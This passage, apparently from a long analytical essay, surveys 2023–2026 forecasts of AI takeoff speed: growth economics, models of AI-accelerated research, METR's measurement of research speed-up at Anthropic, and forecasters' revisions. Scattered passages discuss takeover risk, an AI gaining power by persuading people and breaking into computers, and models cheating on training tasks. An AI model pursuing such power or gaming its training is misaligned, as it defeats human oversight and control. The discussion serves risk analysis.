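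Neither doubling has begun, so it is too early to classify the takeoff as slow or fast, but the test already limits which forecasts are consistent. Suppose output starts doubling yearly in January 2030. For that takeoff to count as slow, output must first double in the four years from January 2026. If it grows by 3% in both 2026 and 2027, it must grow by about 37% in both 2028 and 2029. Anyone who expects explosive growth by 2030 but finds 37% growth in those years implausible is predicting a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even if AI itself improves smoothly.

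### Can capabilities explode without the economy?

*If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) contrasts two forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year over the next few years, while Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year under certain conditions.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding but doubt that economic growth will too. They call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They advise people to think first about how rich a country will be, because growth rates are misleading. A country that becomes twice as rich in 15 years grows by only 4.7% a year. If it grew by 16.6% a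 year, it would become ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible in theory. Normally each extra machine adds less than the last, because there are no extra workers to use it. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, that limit disappears, and even a textbook model can produce an explosion. But they think this would require five things at once:

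- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

Much of the argument depends on what economists call weak links, the tasks that hold back production when everything around them gets faster. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation. A computer does it almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. As an illustration, suppose every product requires all tasks in fixed proportions, machines do a share *s* of the work for free, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Then

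output per worker = 1 / (1 − *s*)

compared with 1 before automation. Automating half the work doubles output, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. Spread over 15 years, these are Moll and Imas's 4.7% and 16.6% a year. Explosive growth therefore requires machines to take over nearly everything, including the awkward parts of jobs.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in 2016 that computers would make radiologists unnecessary. Computers have since learned to read scans very well, but William Blair's *The Work AI Cannot Reach* reports that radiologists are more numerous and better paid than ever, because their job combines reading scans with other tasks that are hard to separate from it. Moll and Imas call such jobs "messy". People may also keep paying for human company or scarce land while spending a shrinking share of their income on whatever AI makes cheap.

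Moll has bet on his view. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. At these odds, MacAskill's side of the bet is favourable to anyone who thinks the chance of such growth is above 20%, if money is worth as much to them after the growth as before it.

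People who take explosive growth seriously reply that the remaining weak links may not need human workers. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that robot software can already learn about as well as people and mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the main limits after 2030 will be things like energy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add that AI workers could multiply much faster than people, and that automating many jobs within a short period would raise output sharply even without faster invention.

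Besiroglu also argued in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that double-digit growth has occurred many times in poorer countries catching up with richer ones. This is good evidence that economies can build factories and roads that quickly, but weaker evidence about the richest countries, which have nobody to copy. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that adding obstacles such as labour frictions and nervous investors to an economic model slowed growth less than its researchers had expected. They still thought it a mistake to be nearly certain either way about explosive growth.

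The two sides disagree mostly about how much work machines can take over and how soon. Moll and Imas have the better case for the next few years, because firms still use AI in shallow ways and physical work has changed little. Their case is weaker for longer forecasts, since the formula gives enormous gains once the human share becomes small.

Weak links don't by themselves make a takeoff sudden. In the same simple example, suppose machines take over another 10% of all work every year. Output doubles after five years and is five times its original level after eight. It first doubles within a single year in the ninth year, after tripling over the previous four, so the takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test. In this model, steady automation passes the test whenever the whole process takes at least four years. A takeoff fails if firms leave capable AI largely unused and then automate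 everything in less than four years.

AI might also become dangerous before it overcomes the weak links. Jones points out that when production depends on every link, damaging just one can do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it could run a hospital or build a house.

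## 2023–2026: Models of AI speeding up AI research

Nobody had measured Yudkowsky's *k* or Bostrom's recalcitrance. In 2023 Davidson published a report for Open Philanthropy that used quantities economists try to estimate, such as how much progress a doubling of research spending brings. He described it as Yudkowsky's 2013 argument with quantitative predictions. In the model, AI improves steadily, without a sudden jump in ability, as developers train it with more effective compute. It then takes over more of the research that raises effective compute, and so improves faster.

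### From 20% to 100% of tasks

Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include any mental work people do in their jobs, such as a plumber deciding how to fix a leak. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from using the AI and could rearrange their work within a year if they made it a priority. It also means that there is enough computing power for AI to replace everyone who does the task. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

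This definition concerns what AI could do, and AI's actual effects might come much later. The full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, calls the first capabilities takeoff and the second impact takeoff. Davidson thought impact was probably more important but harder to forecast, because it depends on regulation and scarce equipment. Christiano had guessed that each doubling of world output would take about half as long as the one before. Davidson guessed that a couple of doublings would take a third or a quarter as long, and he gave more than a 20% chance to one taking less than an eighth as long. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 each took between a third and a half as long as the one before.

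The model's first input is the size of the gap, meaning how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every task than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. He got a smaller estimate from human brains. If a brain 10% larger adds about 5 IQ points, one ten times larger adds about 120, which he thought would be enough. Training a model ten times larger might take 100 times as much compute. But if the hardest tasks require training with feedback only after weeks or months, the gap could be more than 100,000-fold.

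Developers cross the gap by increasing effective compute, which, as in Cotra's model, rises with spending, cheaper computing power and better algorithms. At first it grows about fivefold a year, partly because a developer can give its largest training run a growing share of the world's AI chips. Once that share can't grow further, growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year. On average, effective compute rises roughly tenfold every two years, so developers cross a 10,000-fold gap in eight years.

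This calculation leaves out any help from AI. To include it, Davidson used a formula for how much research speeds up when AI does a fraction *x* of the tasks:

minimum speed-up = 1 / (1 − *x*)

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − *x*)³

The weak-links formula gives the minimum speedup. The maximum applies when AI labour is unlimited, which partly makes up for the scarcity of human work. The exponent in the formula for the maximum comes from Davidson's guess about how far one kind of work can replace another. Under these formulas, automating half the tasks speeds up research by a factor of two to eight, and automating three-quarters speeds it up by a factor of four to 64.

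With more careful assumptions about investment, takeoff in Davidson's best-guess simulation took about 12 years without AI's help and about five with it. He then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The median takeoff took about three years, and the middle 80% took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median was shorter than five years partly because scenarios in which full automation is easy also tend to have a small gap, and partly because AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In the median results, progress sped up during takeoff.

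| Years before AI can automate everything | Doubling time of algorithm efficiency | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 21 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Davidson warned that the figures for world output were too high, because the model lets everyone use new AI immediately. After allowing for delays, and for a roughly 6% chance of a jump worth more than ten years of progress, he kept his median estimate for the length of takeoff at three years. He gave a 10% chance to a takeoff shorter than about four months and a 10% chance to one longer than 20 years.

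Davidson's model is a good argument that continuous progress can be fast. He agreed with Christiano that takeoff would probably be continuous, but found that it could still be very fast. The three-year figure is much less certain, mainly because nobody knows the size of the gap. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 gives only an impression of progress, and Davidson himself called extrapolating IQ to a brain ten times larger "heroic". Some errors probably also made takeoff look too slow. For example, he followed Cotra in assuming that algorithms double in efficiency only every 2.5 years, and later data show much faster progress.

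Davidson's model also supports Raemon's point that a slower takeoff may arrive sooner. If the training needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap gives limited AI more time to speed up research.

### When each doubling gets shorter

Davidson expected the step from full automation to superintelligence to take less than a year. He estimated that people alone were already doubling the efficiency of AI software about once a year. AI that could do all the research would increase research labour more than tenfold, so he thought the next doubling might take a month or less. Progress after that depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.

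Daniel Eth and Davidson examined this question in 2025, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The answer turns on a number called *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If *S* is efficiency and *R* is that total, then

*S* ∝ *R*^*r*

To double *S*, the total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But software that is twice as efficient also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The time needed changes by the ratio of the two:

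time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) / 2

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling requires 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 89% as long. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling requires 2.38 times as much research and takes 119% as long. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

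| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 months | 2 months | 4.8 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 months | 0.63 months | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 months | 0.27 months | 1.6 days | 3.4 months |

If *r* is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period, about nine months when *r* is 1.2. If *r* is below 1, progress keeps slowing but can still be much faster than it would be with human researchers. When *r* is 0.8, AI completes ten doublings in about two years, compared with ten years for people at one doubling a year.

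An *r* slightly above 1 also produces less acceleration than the word "explosion" suggests. At 1.2, progress becomes ten times faster than at full automation only after about 20 doublings of efficiency, a millionfold gain. At 1.9, it takes about seven doublings, or a 130-fold gain. If algorithms can improve only a thousandfold before they approach a limit, progress would become ten times faster at 1.9 but not at 1.2.

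Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, tried to allow for such limits. They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate from chips and software together, but the explosion would achieve it through software alone. Either result would be an enormous change, but much slower than the hours or weeks Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008.

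### Estimating *r*

Davidson's 2023 model already included an estimate of *r*. From shaky historical data, he found about 1.25 doublings of software for each doubling of cumulative research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, looked at three subfields of AI and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

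The data behind these estimates are poor. When growth is steady, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a wide range of estimates for both. Estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. Staff at the leading companies have grown about two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If efficiency triples while research effort grows 2.5-fold, *r* is 1.2. If efficiency grows tenfold, *r* is 2.5. But if efficiency grows 2.5-fold and research effort grows as fast as the stock of chips, *r* is less than 0.8.

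Ho and Whitfill had to guess at the amount of research effort, and for software they had only an average growth rate. Their estimate of *r* also depends on whether academic research is included. It has probably grown more slowly than research inside companies, so including it would raise *r*. They concluded that the evidence for values above 1 was suggestive but very uncertain, and that experiments would help more than further analysis of the same historical data. Companies could also help by publishing how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share spent on AI labour.

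Even a good historical estimate of *r* might not apply after automation. The numbers of researchers and chips have grown together, so it's hard to tell from past data what would happen if the number of researchers grew far faster than the number of chips. *r* may also fall as the easiest improvements run out.

Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether AI already contributes enough to AI research for progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips. They roughly calculated that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Gains reported by engineers suggest about 9% since coding agents arrived, though the figure seems to be rising. This approach is useful because it can be applied before full automation, but engineers' reports of their own productivity are weak evidence.

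### Experiments, data and awkward tasks

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and nearly all the rest went into experiments and training runs for models that were never released. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. But these AI researchers would have to share the same machines to run their experiments.

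How much a fixed supply of chips would slow AI research depends on how large experiments have to be. If a new idea is convincing only after a test that uses 1% of the computing power of a full training run, a company could multiply its researchers by a thousand and still run no more of these tests on the same chips. Chan and colleagues report that a software explosion appears impossible if experiments have to grow as fast as training runs. Computing power would limit progress much less if small tests were enough. Researchers can already use OpenAI's scaling laws to predict the performance of large models from small ones, and a huge AI workforce could look for better ways to do this. It could also choose its experiments more carefully and find mistakes before running them.

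Past progress in algorithms gives some reason to think that a limited supply of chips could slow AI research. One analysis found that algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have depended on models getting bigger, and that part would slow if the number of chips stopped growing. A study of how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing was inconclusive, so a possible shortage of computing power remains the strongest reason to doubt estimates of *r* above 1.

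Data could also run short. After 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain the present rate of progress, and people may struggle to write examples for systems more capable than themselves. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem where a computer can check the work. AI research suits this method better than biology does, because an AI can change a training program and quickly see whether it runs better.

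AI self-improvement might produce an explosion in only a narrow set of skills. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, AI becomes extremely good at the skills needed to improve algorithms, which are all the self-improvement loop requires, while broader skills such as running a business improve much more slowly. Such an explosion would still affect mathematics and programming, but it might have little effect on the rest of the economy.

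Other objections concern the parts of research that AI can't do, which are weak links like those in the wider economy. If choosing which project to pursue still takes human judgement, that step could hold back the rest of the research. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model of both software and hardware research in which automation can still cause an explosion if it spreads fast enough. They acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks matter.

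The bottleneck can also be a part of the technology that AI doesn't help to improve. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI eliminates nearly all the computing one of them needs, training still takes about half as much computing power as before, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding. Such a spurt could look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

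### The time around the loop

A leading model can take three months or more to train, and AI researchers can't use it until it is finished, however many of them there are. They can partly get around this delay by improving the existing model with further training or better tools, and by making training more efficient. Eth and Davidson considered AI that keeps shortening its successors' training through such efficiency gains. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach could go.

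*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) showed that this delay matters more than the usual equations suggest. An AI has to finish an improvement before anyone can benefit from it, but most models treat self-improvement as a continuous process, like interest that compounds at every instant. Ord calls the time it takes to finish an improvement the "generation time", a term also used for nuclear chain reactions.

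The equation *dA/dt* = *A*² shows the difference between continuous improvement and improvement in rounds. Suppose ability *A* starts at 1 and *t* counts periods of three months. If *A* improves continuously, it reaches infinity after one period. If the improvement arrives only at the end of each period, *A* is 2 after one period, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and it passes three million at 15 months. This growth is much faster than exponential, but *A* never becomes infinite in a finite time, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite time and each adds a finite amount.

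Ord proved that the curve can approach a vertical line only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit. The rounds must therefore get shorter quickly enough. If the first takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into six months, and ability grows without limit in that time even if each round adds only one unit. If instead the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total time has no limit, and ability stays finite at every date however much each round adds.

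Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could fall close to zero. Designing new chipmaking machines can take decades, and improving the training of a new model takes months. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around itself in seconds, but these are a small part of what makes it capable, so he expects the gains to run out quickly. He suggests that progress may speed up while AI replaces people and the generation time shrinks, then settle into very fast exponential growth once that time can't shrink any further, and finally level off.

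Ord's result weakens predictions based on the last part of the curve, where doublings take hours or minutes. In the table for *r* = 1.9, the tenth doubling takes less than two days, which is possible only if AI can find, test and install improvements that fast. The result doesn't refute the standard equations, since hardly anyone who uses them expects AI to become infinitely capable. It also makes *r* less decisive, because whether growth explodes depends on the whole path, not only on the returns measured over one stretch of it. Ord still counts a measured value of *r* as evidence, but thinks companies should also report their generation times.

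His result gives little reassurance about safety. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, progress would not explode, but the world would still get a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

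## 2025–2026: Measured acceleration and the positions now

Models of an intelligence explosion depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which forecasters had to guess for years. On 5 November 2026, METR published a measurement of this speedup after working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Within days, several prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier, although Anthropic has kept much of the evidence secret.

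### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

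METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

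When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 times the old pace of progress to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores misleading. Or Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals. Progress that used to take two years would take about 17 months at 1.4 times the old pace, compared with less than 13 months at 1.9 times.

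METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. People were still running the research, and AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

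The scores also bear on the old question of whether progress comes in jumps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, on an otherwise unchanged trend. The models Anthropic was using internally don't fit that pattern, and including them makes the trend steeper. This looks like a mild case of what Christiano acknowledged in 2021, that outsiders might see a jump where a private project had made steady progress.

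Nobody outside the two organisations can check the main conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material, which included measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so the unpublished part of the case isn't necessarily stronger than the public part.

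METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. These facts don't make the estimate wrong, but they matter most for the 80% figure. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that figure, so the public has only METR's judgement.

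METR had at least shown that it would criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. Six months later, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research in this way.

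The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra thinks it already has. The published figure of 1.9 is just under two, and its confidence interval extends well to either side. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

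### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra works at METR, though she took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up human researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Suppose effective compute normally doubles four times a year, with two doublings from more training compute and two from better algorithms. If the overall pace doubles to eight while training compute still supplies two, better algorithms have to supply six, three times as many as before. Cotra gives a range of roughly two to three times because it is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

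Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With a fixed supply of computing power, doubling the pace of research requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra arrives at a speed-up of perhaps ten times, in which every researcher thinks, reads and types ten times as fast, which is worth far more to a company than ten times as many staff.

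The answer depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If labour counted for two-thirds of the result and computing power for one-third, tripling the pace would take only about five times as much labour. If those weights were reversed, it would take 27 times as much. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially more or less than ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weak support, because METR had warned in May that surveys like this one rarely get well-calibrated answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

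Other researchers had recently thought such gains unlikely. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up from Claude Mythos in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that they were very unlikely to be working four times as fast at everything. Its full title adds that a real fourfold gain would radically shorten the author's timelines. Cotra's calculation now implies a gain at least that large, if METR's estimate is about right.

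She concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the same unknowns as before, mainly how fast improvements get harder to find and how much a fixed supply of chips slows researchers, and one doubling of the pace isn't enough to determine either.

### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that became widely known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. The group has since come to expect these events somewhat later. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of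 the world's best human researchers without AI.

METR's assessment surprised Lifland and his colleagues. They calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

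They tried several ways of estimating the date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, at a constant percentage rate | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
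| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Use the group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is limited evidence that they are right, because several of the methods extend trends from the same company over the same short period and could all be wrong together. The earliest date comes from simulated histories to which the group's model had assigned a very low probability. In a typical history from that set, AI's judgement about what to research already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with METR's test, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. When the group also required AI's effect in May to have been only 1.2-fold, the predicted date moved later.

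A very surprising result is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Someone who had given a 1.7-fold effect a 4% chance, and then saw an estimate with such a wide range of error, should expect something between the old forecast and the new figure. The group reached no firm conclusion about why its model had been wrong.

Mowshowitz thought forecasters had less excuse for being surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists people who revised their forecasts, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

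### Christiano's one in three

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30% in 2018 and kept that estimate after the 2021 debate. In 2022 he wrote that an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad might raise it to 50%. He has since led AI safety work for the American government and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he spoke as a private citizen and gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought it would be well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them significantly.

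News reports of the lectures he gave that month contain other numbers. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover something like a coin flip. He also put the chance that misaligned AI would end normal life for his listeners within a year at "maybe 20 percent." These numbers don't conflict, because the coin flip estimate is for a reckless race and has no one-year limit, while the 20% includes people who suffer collateral damage as well as those whom an AI kills or enslaves.

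Christiano's forecast of superintelligence within a year is about timing, so it can't simply replace his old 30% for a fast takeoff, but it does affect how likely one is. Suppose superintelligence arrived in November 2027 and world output began doubling every year in January 2029. If output had grown by 3% in each of the three years to the end of 2027, it would have to grow by 83% in 2028 to complete a four-year doubling first, which is nearly a one-year doubling in itself. If superintelligence did arrive within a year, to which Christiano gives one chance in three, the takeoff would therefore almost certainly be fast by his own definition, unless superintelligence took several years to affect the economy.

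The events leading up to takeoff still look more like what Paul Christiano described in his 2018 essay than like a "brain in a box in a basement". Large companies have invested heavily, and AI that can't yet do research alone is already speeding it up. Christiano had predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. His critics had asked how long the mediocre stage would last. He has moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's view of how little time there may be, but much less towards his view of how AI will develop in that time.

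Christiano also expects a system trained entirely inside a data centre to be dangerous outside it. He thinks it could be good at learning from real experience, and that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He thinks correcting the ways models cheat on their training tasks will help for the next few generations, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out how to do it during the explosion. In 2018 it seemed that gradual progress would give developers years to practise on weaker systems, but that practice would now have to fit into months.

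### Yudkowsky and Soares

In August 2025, a month before their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared, Yudkowsky and Soares set out their position with four colleagues in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They expected AI with the full generality of a human mind to lead quickly to superintelligence.

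Their evidence was that computers rarely stay at the human level for long, as in Go and in predicting the structures of proteins.

Both are narrow tasks with clear right answers. In general work, AI has for several years been better than people at some things and worse at others, and Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance from a village idiot to Einstein. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives two reasons why progress might slow near the top of the human range. First, training data makes it easier to improve within that range than beyond it. Second, when an AI first beats experts in some contest, it will probably do so by being vastly superhuman in a few skills while remaining an idiot in others, whereas genius requires excellence in many skills at once.

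*My AI Opinions* also measures takeoff as the gap between AGI and an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year if given its own laboratories and factories. This is a more useful endpoint than "superintelligence". A system could win every mathematics competition and still be far from that endpoint. AI's mathematics results in 2026 support MIRI's point that AI may match human experts only briefly, but they provide little evidence about what AI could do with laboratories and factories.

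### The case for slower change

Six weeks before METR's assessment, Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, published the best-known sceptical article of the autumn. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) disputed the widespread belief that self-improving AI would soon produce a fast takeoff. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who commissioned the article after a long private debate with Naam, summarises it as concluding that an intelligence explosion is not imminent.

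Naam compared models' test results with their much weaker performance on real company work, and METR's assessment doesn't remove the doubts this raises. METR's twofold estimate also rests on well-specified tasks, and METR says the connection to broader real-world ability is uncertain. However, AI research could speed up before office work does, because a researcher can often test an AI's suggestion by running it. Naam's comparison is therefore better evidence against an economy transformed by 2028 than against faster research at AI companies.

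In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), George Hotz, a programmer who founded the hardware company comma, says he once believed Yudkowsky's account of a hard takeoff but changed his mind after trying to build physical products. Suppliers send the wrong part, components fail at random after 20 minutes, and chips warp in the oven. Shipping from China takes three weeks and making a chip takes three months, however intelligent the customer is. Hotz thinks intelligence is the current bottleneck for a few things, but he doesn't think anyone can take over the world with a language model's output. In the long run, he expects machines, or some hybrid of people and machines, to succeed humanity.

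Hotz's argument is strong against any forecast in which an AI builds a new industrial base within days, which Yudkowsky had considered possible in 2008. It is weaker against a software explosion, because better algorithms run on chips that companies already own, so nothing has to be shipped across the Pacific. An AI that could persuade people, break into computers and direct human workers would also have ways to gain power before it had its own factories. The delays Hotz describes would still give people time to respond if they noticed that they were losing control of the software.

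Patel also asked Christiano in their interview why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled, a question that anyone who expects an explosion soon needs to answer. Slower revenue growth is weak evidence against faster research, though, because revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers change the way they work. It is stronger evidence against the older gradualist expectation that economic effects would keep pace with AI's abilities.

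By late November, Smith had come to suspect that arguing about an intelligence explosion was the wrong way to frame AI safety. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026), he observes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco concerns whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow down to prevent an explosion. His view has some merit, since AI that merely kept improving at its 2026 pace could seriously damage computer systems. But whether an explosion happens still affects how long governments and companies have to prepare.

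### Old disputes in a new form

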